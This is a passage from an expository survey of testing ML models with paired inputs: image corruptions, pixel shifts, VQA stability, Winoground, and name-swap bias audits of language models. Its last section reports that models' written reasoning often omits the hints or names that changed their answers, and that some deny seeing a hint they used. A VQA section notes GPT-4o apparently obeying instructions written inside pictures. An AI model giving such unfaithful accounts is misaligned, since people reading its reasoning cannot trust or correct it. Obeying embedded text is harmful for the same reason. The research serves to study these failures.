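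For some commercial models, asking the model which sentence is grammatical may be the only option. Shortly before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

When asked which of two sentences is grammatical, many models favour an option because of its position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) therefore presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the model chooses the same sentence both times. A model that always answers "1" would score 100% if the grammatical sentence always came first. With both orders, it scores 50% and never chooses the same sentence both times for a pair.

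## Images and videos that differ in one respect

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the camera moves slightly or fog drifts in, so testers can easily make many answer-preserving pairs of images. Answer-changing pairs take more work because someone has to find or create a second image that differs in the detail that determines the answer.

### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two test sets from ImageNet, whose photographs a classifier sorts into 1,000 classes. For one of them, *ImageNet-C*, they applied 15 operators to each photograph. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight, and four make digital changes such as pixelation. Each operator has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph.

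Some of these changes alter more than one thing. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the altered images as lightly compressed files, so a picture with added noise also has some compression damage. They describe the severity as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", and the strongest changes may also hide the object from people.

Some corruptions do more harm than others, so the researchers divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(*f*, *c*, *s*) is the share of pictures that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, then

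corruption error = Σ E(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σ E(AlexNet, *c*, *s*), with both sums over the five severities

AlexNet misclassifies an average of 81.9% of the foggy pictures. ResNet-50, a later network, has a corruption error of 66% for fog, which means its error rate is 66% of AlexNet's, or about 54%.

The other test set, *ImageNet-P*, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes a little at a time, for example by sliding sideways one pixel per frame. The *flip probability* is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier gives different answers. With *m* sequences of *n* frames each,

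flip probability = (number of times the answer to frame *j* differs from the answer to frame *j* − 1) / *m*(*n* − 1)

In sequences with added noise, each frame gets fresh noise rather than more noise on top of the last frame's, so its prediction is compared with the prediction for the clean first frame. A network's *flip rate* is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When a picture's scale changes, ResNet-18's prediction changes between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames and AlexNet's between 23.5%, so ResNet-18 has a flip rate of 66%.

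The table gives averages over all the operators, in percent. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's ordinary error before dividing, so it compares how much accuracy each network lost.

| Network | Ordinary error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
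| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruption barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Corruption raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% to about 79% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%, so they lost 35 and 37 points of accuracy. But AlexNet was less accurate to begin with, so it kept only 37% of its original accuracy while ResNet-50 kept 51%, which suggests that robustness did improve.

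Corruption error and flip rate also rank some networks differently. VGG-19 makes more errors than ResNet-18 on corrupted pictures but flips less often between frames. The flip rate doesn't depend on the right answer, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would get the best possible score, zero. It also counts a lasting change only once. If a classifier's answer changes from right to wrong halfway through a 31-frame sequence and stays wrong, the flip probability is one in 30, although the classifier gets about half the frames wrong.

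The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later criticism that ImageNet-C understates robustness in many applications. The benchmark assumes that a model has no information about a corruption in advance, even after processing many images with the same corruption. For example, a camera on a foggy road takes thousands of foggy pictures, and a system could adapt to them.

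### Shifting a picture by one pixel

A one-pixel shift moves the whole picture sideways or up and down, as a tiny movement of the camera would, whereas the one-pixel attack described earlier recolours a single pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018) applied such shifts to 1,000 random ImageNet pictures in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They made one fixed kind of change to every picture rather than searching for a harmful shift.

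The result depended on how the pictures were prepared. The paper tested VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the first two in versions from two software packages. With a cropped photograph, moving the crop window by one pixel changed 5% to 14% of the networks' answers. With a photograph shrunk and placed on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed 11% to 29%. The paper's headline figure of up to 30% therefore applies to small pictures in a black frame, which look unlike anything in the networks' training data. The lower figures, for ordinary crops, agree with ImageNet-P, where ResNet-50 changed its answer on about 5% of one-pixel shifts.

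These networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. If the picture moves, the filter's responses should move with it, and their total should stay the same. But to save computation, most of these networks *downsample*, keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one. The table shows how this can change the total, using Azulay and Weiss's example of a filter that responds at one position.

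| Step | Original picture | Picture shifted by one | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second response | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Blur the responses instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Blur, then keep every second one | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Then discard values of 5 or less | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

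Without blurring, downsampling skips the response in one picture and keeps it in the other. Blurring spreads the response over several positions, so the totals are equal again. However, neural networks also contain steps that discard low values, and the last row shows that such a step can bring back the difference. Networks that blurred before downsampling still changed their answers on about 15% of the small framed pictures. A network with no downsampling was unaffected by shifts, but it processed the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 and would need far more computation for large ones.

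Developers also train networks on randomly placed crops, which should teach the networks to ignore position. Azulay and Weiss found that this works mainly for pictures similar to the training data. Photographers tend to put a dog's face in the centre of the frame, and shifting such typical pictures by one pixel hardly ever changed the answers. For the least typical pictures, the same shift changed close to 30% of the answers.

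Fragility can vary just as much within one class. In Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, rotating one picture of a bird made a classifier label it as an airplane, a cat or a dog, depending on the angle. The same rotations of another bird picture caused no errors. A test suite with few base inputs could easily contain only robust ones.

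### Larger models and realistic shifts

Larger training sets reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models including OpenCLIP and DINOv2, both trained on huge collections of images. They imitated a turning camera by moving a crop within a larger photograph, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered on the other side. The table gives the share of pictures affected by one-pixel shifts.

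| Model | A random shift changes the class | At least one shift changes the class | At least one shift changes the most similar picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used each model's internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. They based their main claim, that one-pixel shifts significantly change the representation of about 40% of images, on this measure. The measure is strict because a class can contain several nearly identical matches, and a tiny change may alter which one ranks first. DINOv2's classification changed for far fewer pictures.

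AFC is a network whose design guarantees the same answer after a *cyclic* shift, in which the column that leaves on one side reappears on the other. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies a similar idea to transformers, the type of network behind most recent models. Random cyclic shifts changed 16.3% of the original transformer's answers and 0.8% of the redesigned one's, with no loss of accuracy. But a moving camera brings new scenery into view, and in tests of AFC the guarantee held only partly under such shifts.

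Crop selection works with any classifier and needs no new training. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and the classifier receives only the crop with the highest score. Two pictures that differ by a small shift contain almost the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. Crop selection lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

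A vision–language model takes a picture and text as input and can answer questions about the picture. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each picture and asked the same question about all of them. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average share of edits that changed the answer, and the second is the share of pictures for which at least one edit changed it.

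| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 6%, 17% | 8%, 19% | 7%, 17% |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 7%, 17% | 8%, 18% | 7%, 17% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 8%, 17% | 8%, 15% | 8%, 16% |
| Red text across the picture | 9%, 25% | 34%, 92% | 12%, 41% |
| All 27 edits | 7%, 36% | 14%, 93% | 8%, 49% |

The second figure counts any failure across a set of edits, so it grows with the number of edits. The first is easier to interpret, but only if we know how often the model changes its answer when the input stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling but report no repeated runs on identical input. In Kim and colleagues' portrait study, two later GPT models changed 9% and 12% of their answers on identical input, so a rate of 8% for GPT-4o might be mostly noise. The result for Qwen, which the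 researchers ran themselves, is more likely to reflect the edits. In one example, a shift of two pixels changed Qwen's answer about whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and the probability of the answer changed by a large amount instead of just crossing 50%.

Some of the edits change the right answer. For example, rotating the picture could change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", a question from NaturalBench, the set of questions used here.

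The red text tests something different because it gives an instruction, such as "You must answer 'I don't know'". GPT-4o's high rate may show that it follows instructions written inside pictures, which would be a security problem but not a failure to see the picture. The instruction's effects can also partly cancel out when accuracy is averaged across questions. In one comparison, adding "Answer 'No'" lowered accuracy from 73% to 52% on questions whose correct answer was yes and raised it from 81% to 92% on questions whose correct answer was no. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would fall by only 5 points.

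An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the edit had no effect on the model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that overlaying text on a picture shifted a model's internal representation of it even when the answer stayed the same.

### Changing one feature of a scene

SeFaR, the testing method from Mozumder and colleagues, changes something that a person could name, such as the colour of the car in front, whereas shifts and blur affect the whole picture. The tester starts with a requirement that has a condition and an outcome. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car under test must not accelerate. The base inputs are pictures that meet the condition and on which the network already behaves correctly.

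An edit should change only the chosen feature and look realistic, and repeated edits should cover a range of variations. The condition must also remain true. If φ is the condition, ψ is the required outcome, N is the network and *x*′ is the edited picture, a failure is a case where

φ(*x*′) is true and ψ(N(*x*′)) is false

The tester lists features in a tree that runs from general to specific, for example from the vehicle in front to its colour and then to blue. SeFaR searches the tree in rounds:

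1. An image generator makes ten edits of each base picture for each feature.
2. The network processes the edits, and the program keeps those that lead to the wrong outcome.
3. A vision–language model compares each of these pictures with its original and describes what changed.
4. The program groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and picks the most common groups as likely causes.
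5. The next round tests those narrower features.

The descriptions can reveal causes that the tester hadn't thought of. Teal, for instance, was not in the original list of colours.

Mozumder and colleagues tested three networks. One controls a simulated car, one detects traffic cones and pedestrians for an experimental NASA rover, and one marks big rocks in photographs from Mars. The table gives some of the failure rates. The researchers generated 1,000 edits per feature from 100 base pictures, so each feature had far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

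| Required outcome | Feature changed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards the vehicle ahead | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
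| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

The researchers conclude that combining changes makes failures more likely. That is true of the lighting and the pole, but 48% of the combined edits would fail even if each change caused failures independently at its own rate. Adding a change can also reduce failures, as a green truck caused fewer than a green vehicle.

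An image generator redraws the picture, and flaws in its drawing might cause some failures. Mozumder and colleagues report no control in which the generator redrew a picture without changing the feature. The large gap between green and blue is some evidence against drawing flaws as the cause, because the same generator drew both colours, though it may draw one of them less naturally.

Separate classifiers judged that 93.4% of edits across the three systems, and 91.3% of those for the simulated car, still met the condition. In the remaining cases, an apparent failure might have been correct behaviour. The researchers inspected some of the rejected edits and thought the classifiers had been too strict. They reported that 16.3% of tests overall revealed a weakness, but this overstates the average because it leaves out most of the combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures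 in the first round.

Replacing the entire background caused far more failures than most narrower edits, with failure rates of 64%, 86% and 90% for three of the driving requirements. Such an edit changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell from these rates which changes matter.

### Captions with the same words in a different order

All these edits are meant to keep the correct answer the same. Models seem to have more trouble with edits that should change it. *PARC* (2025) found that vision–language models handled simple rephrasing better than edits that change the answer. Swapping the picture, or replacing a word in the question with its opposite, left the models hardly more consistent than random guessing.

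*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) changes the picture and the text together. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that treated a caption as an unordered list of words couldn't tell the two captions apart.

The models in the study give a score *s*(C, I) to the match between a caption C and a picture I. Caption C₀ belongs to picture I₀, and C₁ to I₁. Thrush and colleagues then ask three things of the four possible scores:

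- The *text score* is 1 if the model prefers the right caption for both pictures: *s*(C₀, I₀) > *s*(C₁, I₀) and *s*(C₁, I₁) > *s*(C₀, I₁).
- The *image score* is 1 if it prefers the right picture for both captions: *s*(C₀, I₀) > *s*(C₀, I₁) and *s*(C₁, I₁) > *s*(C₁, I₀).
- The *group score* is 1 if the model passes both tests.

Suppose the model gives four independent random scores without ties. The text score requires two comparisons that share no scores, and each comes out right half the time, so the chance of passing is ½ × ½ = 1/4. The same holds for the image score. The group score requires both correct matches to score higher than both incorrect ones. Of the 24 ways to rank four scores, four put the correct matches in the top two places, so the chance is 4/24 = 1/6. This is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 because the text and image tests use the same four scores and tend to succeed together.

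| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| LXMERT | 19.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

Every model's image score was below chance. A model can do worse than chance if it rates the same picture higher for both captions, because it then gets one comparison right and the other wrong, and scores zero on that item. Most models had a group score of zero when both pictures came from the same series of photographs, which suggests that they could hardly distinguish the pictures.

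The human scores are based on the average of yes-or-no judgments from at least ten crowdworkers for each combination of picture and caption, so they don't show how well one person would do alone. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

### What else the items test

A model can fail an item for reasons other than misunderstanding word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) read all 400 items, labelled those with some other complication, and found only 171 without one.

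In 38 items, an important detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's image and group scores on these items were zero. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), citing earlier work, reports that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. One item requires the model to know that a lizard is cold-blooded. Another describes a boat with the words "the water rests below the sail".

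Some captions fit both pictures. "The kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" is meant for a picture of a child holding the glass at their side, while the other caption describes a child looking through it. All ten crowdworkers accepted the first caption for both pictures. A model that judges each combination separately, as these people did, cannot take into account that the other caption is a better fit for the child looking through the glass.

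A few items are easier than intended because the swapped words change meaning, as in idioms or compounds such as "banana split". These were the only items on which CLIP did better than chance on all three scores. CLIP still had trouble with the 171 uncomplicated items, so the complications explain only part of its poor result.

Diwan and colleagues also gave the models an easier task, which was to rank all 800 pictures in the dataset against each caption. CLIP ranked the right picture first for 32.9% of captions and in the top two for 54.4%. A model can get the right picture into the top two without telling the two pictures in an item apart, so much of CLIP's difficulty lay in choosing between them. LXMERT ranked the right picture in the top five for only 18.6% of captions. It often couldn't find roughly the right scene, so its low Winoground score is weak evidence of how it handles word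 order.

To find the source of the difficulty, Diwan and colleagues reworded the captions so that the two in each item no longer used exactly the same words. The models' internal representations of the two captions were then easy to tell apart, but the models did no better at matching the captions to pictures. The researchers suggest that the models' main weakness was in combining the text with the picture rather than in understanding the text.

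### Answering without looking at the picture

Many tests of this kind show a model one picture with a right caption and a wrong one. If a program makes the wrong caption by swapping words, it can turn "a man eating a pizza" into "a pizza eating a man", which a model can reject without the picture. A *text-only baseline* measures this shortcut by giving a model only the captions.

*SugarCrepe*, a 2023 benchmark, was created because text-only models could solve several earlier benchmarks. It uses wrong captions that a language model wrote to be fluent and plausible, and its items were filtered so that choosing the more sensible or more grammatical caption no longer gave an advantage. This removes the clues that those text-only models used, but another model might find different ones.

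Using the same text with two pictures prevents a model from succeeding by using the text alone. NaturalBench, which Li and colleagues released in 2024, pairs each question with two photographs that have different correct answers. A model that ignores the photographs and always answers a given question the same way never gets both answers right, so its pair accuracy is zero.

In 2025, Krojer and colleagues applied the same rule to video. Their benchmark asks the same question about two very similar videos, where the correct answer is different for each, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Models can take another shortcut with video, because a single frame may reveal the answer. If one clip shows a ball rolling towards a wall and the other shows it rolling away, the two may contain almost the same frames in the opposite order. A model that looked at only one frame,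 or ignored the order of the frames, would tend to give the same answer twice and fail the pair.

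## Audits that change one detail about a person or one hint

An auditor can test a language model on questions whose correct answers nobody can look up, such as whether a company should interview an applicant or how much to offer a stranger for a used bicycle. As in metamorphic testing, the auditor changes the person's name and checks whether the model's answer changes.

### From employers to language models

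Social scientists developed this method, the *correspondence audit*, to detect discrimination by people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews.

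An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so audits of employers usually compare two groups of résumés, with names assigned at random so that the groups are equally good on average. A language model normally doesn't remember earlier requests, so an auditor can submit the same application under both names and repeat each version many times.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used the method on GPT-4 and several other models. They wrote 42 prompts asking for advice about a named person and put 40 names into each one, such as Logan Becker and Jamal Washington. They ran every combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers. All the answers were numbers, so the audit could detect differences too small to change a yes-or-no answer. The prompts came in three versions: one with no details, one with a description, and one with a description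 and a relevant figure. The table shows GPT-4's average answers to three of the questions.

| Question | Details in the prompt | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer for a bicycle | None | $74 | $154 |
| | Model and year | $338 | $342 |
| | Model, year and book value | $394 | $394 |
| Opening offer for a house | None | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| | Size, age and city | $275,710 | $302,528 |
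| | Size, age, city and listed price | $449,412 | $449,675 |
| A city council candidate's chance of winning | None | 43% | 43% |
| | Career | 43% | 43% |
| | Career and campaign funds | 45% | 52% |

When the prompt gives no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 can only guess what kind it is from the seller's name. Including the book value removes the need to guess, and the gap disappears. For the house, however, adding a description created a gap of about $27,000. Some of GPT-4's longer answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

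Salinas and colleagues conclude that including a relevant number in the prompt removes the differences in most scenarios. The council election is an exception, because the gap appeared only when the prompt gave the candidate's campaign funds. They also conclude that GPT-4's advice generally puts Black people at a disadvantage, but their salary results don't fit this conclusion well. They asked GPT-4 for starting salaries in three jobs, each with three levels of detail, and in seven of the nine cases the average offer was slightly higher for Black names. None of the gaps was larger than about 3%.

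The $154 average for white names combines $226 for men and $81 for women, while Black men averaged $86 and Black women $61. Most of the racial gap for bicycles therefore comes from the high offers to white men. Every Black first name was paired with the surname Washington and every white one with Becker, so the audit can't separate the effect of the first names from that of the surnames.

### When context brings the gap back

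Companies that use language models to screen applicants can tell the model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this seems to work. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works in more realistic hiring prompts. They took real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The models included commercial ones, such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open-weight ones, three from Google's Gemma family and one from Mistral.

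With the simple prompts, the open-weight models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, but it reached 15 with some individual warnings. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial gap among employers.

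When the commercial models had to give a short explanation before deciding, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages that praise diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size, so those passages don't seem to explain why the gap favoured Black and female candidates. The company context also changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't identify which part matters.

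Part of the explanation may be that the simple prompts were too easy to pass. The open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. If a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to rejection for a name to change the decision. The same problem arises when a model rejects nearly everyone, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when told to take only the top 10%, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

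The gap an auditor measures belongs to a particular prompt *c*:

gap(*c*) = interview rate with one name in prompt *c* − interview rate with the other name in prompt *c*

A near-zero gap between names in one prompt is no evidence of a near-zero gap in another, because the effect of a name can depend on the rest of the text. To find out whether a screening system treats names equally, an employer has to audit the actual prompt, with real job descriptions and a realistic acceptance rate, and repeat the audit when the prompt changes. Even the realistic prompts in this study mostly lacked a detailed job description.

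Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gap by editing the open-weight models' internal calculations. At each layer, they averaged the activations (the lists of numbers the model calculates for each token) over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u*. They then adjusted every activation *v* to

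*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint along *u*, so the two groups no longer differ in that direction. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

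The edit also had side effects on hiring. In the realistic setting, it raised one Gemma model's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. The researchers attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but this one is too large for that explanation. Even if the gap between the groups were 15 points, raising the less favoured group to the level of the other would raise the average by only 7.5 points.

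### Messages from patients

An audit can also change the style of a person's message. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited 61 questions from cancer patients, which came with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, to answer the questions. The smaller Llama model then extracted three recommendations from every answer, including its own: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a laboratory test.

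The researchers made nine kinds of edit. A language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain, or added colourful language. Simple programs added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the whole message in lower-case or capital letters. The researchers measured the noise floor on the unedited messages and subtracted it. The next table gives the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

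| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
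| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases with a clinician's answer to compare, so it can be higher than the column before it. The university's summary, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine edits, but that figure matches the first column, which counts changes in both directions. The increase in changes towards managing at home was smaller, and for typos it was not statistically significant.

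The direction of the change matters because wrongly sending a patient home is usually the more dangerous mistake. The models' overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a tester who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The errors were also uneven across patients. After the researchers added spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

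Some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. Colourful language had the largest effect, but it also lengthened the messages by 10% to 15%, and the researchers had no control with the same amount of neutral text added. They left out cases such as prostate cancer, where the patient's sex obviously matters, but sex can also matter in less obvious cases. In one of the Reddit messages they quote, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. A score that doctors have widely used for this decision adds a point if the patient is female, so swapping the gender could change the right advice.

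Gourabathina and colleagues ran a second experiment on 1,333 medical exam and dermatology cases, some presented as conversations between a simulated patient and the model. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after each of seven edits. Surprisingly, the drop was almost the same for edits as different as swapping the gender and capitalising the text. Something common to all the edited runs might have contributed, and a control that puts unedited text through the same process could show whether it did.

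MIT News reported that the same edits did not affect human clinicians' accuracy in the team's follow-up work, which was then still under review. The language models in the original study are several generations old, so its percentages don't describe current systems.

### What a name signals

Auditors often describe their results as effects of race, although they changed only a name. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. Respondents were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was common among the children of highly educated Black mothers (Jalen, Nia) than if it was common among the children of less educated Black mothers (DaShawn, Tanisha). A name can also suggest whether a family immigrated recently, and it can suggest a person's age because names go in and out of fashion.

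Names that people reliably recognise as Black also tend to suggest a lower social class, while names that suggest a higher class give a weaker signal of race. Salinas and colleagues chose the names most clearly associated with one race in Gaddis's surveys, including DaShawn and Tanisha, so the low offers for bicycles could reflect what GPT-4 associates with race, with poverty or with both. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers had inferred social class from the names in their experiment, but that result doesn't carry over to a language model.

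An auditor could try to solve this problem by comparing Black and white names that suggest the same class and age, just as An and Rudinger controlled for token length. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection to this kind of comparison. Its main example is sex, but the argument also applies to race. According to the paper, researchers who study the effect of sex treat a group as people who share a trait, and treat the group's social position as something the trait causes. The paper argues that some of these supposed effects are part of what it means to belong to the group.

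Being accepted by shops is part of what makes a banknote money, not an effect of its being money, so it would make little sense to ask how its being money affects the world while holding fixed whether anyone accepts it. In the same way, if a history of exclusion from good schools and jobs is part of what race means in the United States, a comparison that holds education and income fixed has removed part of race itself. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that asking what would have happened if only a person's race had been different may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

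Salinas and colleagues say their audit measures the effect of the name, which does not require isolating race. If GPT-4 advises a buyer to offer Tanisha Washington less than Emily Becker for the same bicycle, Washington loses money whether the model associated her name with race, class or something else. They see such results as possible evidence of *disparate impact* under American law, where a practice that doesn't mention race puts one group at a disadvantage without a sound reason. They don't see them as proof of *disparate treatment*, where someone treats people differently because of their race.

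This reply keeps the measurement valid but limits what an auditor can claim. The result applies only to the names tested, and a list with more names like Jalen and Nia might give a smaller gap. The audit also doesn't settle whether the model should ignore the name. Salinas and colleagues give the example of a model that offers more cautious investment advice to people with names common among racial minorities. Some might defend this by arguing that people with less money should take fewer risks. Calling the pair answer-preserving therefore requires a moral or legal judgment, which the auditor should state.

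Anyone who wants to correct the behaviour may still need to know which signal the model used. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with another clue to race, membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or at a mostly white one such as Emory. The models again favoured candidates whose résumés suggested they were Black, and the internal edit described above greatly reduced the gap. The researchers take this as their strongest evidence that the models were responding to race. However, they derived the edit from texts that signalled race partly through names, so the direction it removed may also carry associations with class.

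### Hints that the model does not mention

A company may not catch such behaviour by reading a model's explanations for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the name and pronouns changed. The model wrote out its reasoning each time and never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it accepted Tamika Williams, saying that her experience, engineering degree and leadership outweighed concerns about her government background and the format of her résumé. It rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, citing much the same concerns. Some of the 63 flips may have been noise, with no influence of race or gender to mention. But the model favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in this test, so noise can't explain them all.

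Either explanation would look reasonable alone, and only comparing them shows that something is missing. Researchers have generalized this test by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. The base input is the question alone, and the edited input adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'd like to hear your view". If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

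In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with hints that pointed to wrong answers. In one test, the user suggested an answer. In another, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. Of 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

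Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some reasoning models have denied seeing a hint while using it. These models are all old now, and the rates may differ for current ones.

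A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance, so the share of switches where the reasoning mentions the hint needs a correction like the one for the noise floor. Suppose a model gives an answer other than B to 1,000 questions with four options. After the researchers add a hint for B, it switches to B on 200 questions and to one of the other two options on 40. If those 40 switches are random, about 20 went to each option, and about 20 would probably have gone to B without the hint. The hint therefore explains about 180 of the 200 switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 cases, the corrected share is 45/180, or 25%, instead of 45/200, or 22.5%.

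The pair can't show how the hint affected the answer. A model might copy B and then invent a justification. Or it might look at B more carefully because of the hint, find a good argument for it and report that argument accurately. In the second case, the model's explanation would be incomplete but not false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test works best as a check on whether people who read a model's reasoning will learn what influenced its answer. For the résumés and most of the hints, they would not have learned this.

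## Experiments that combine changes

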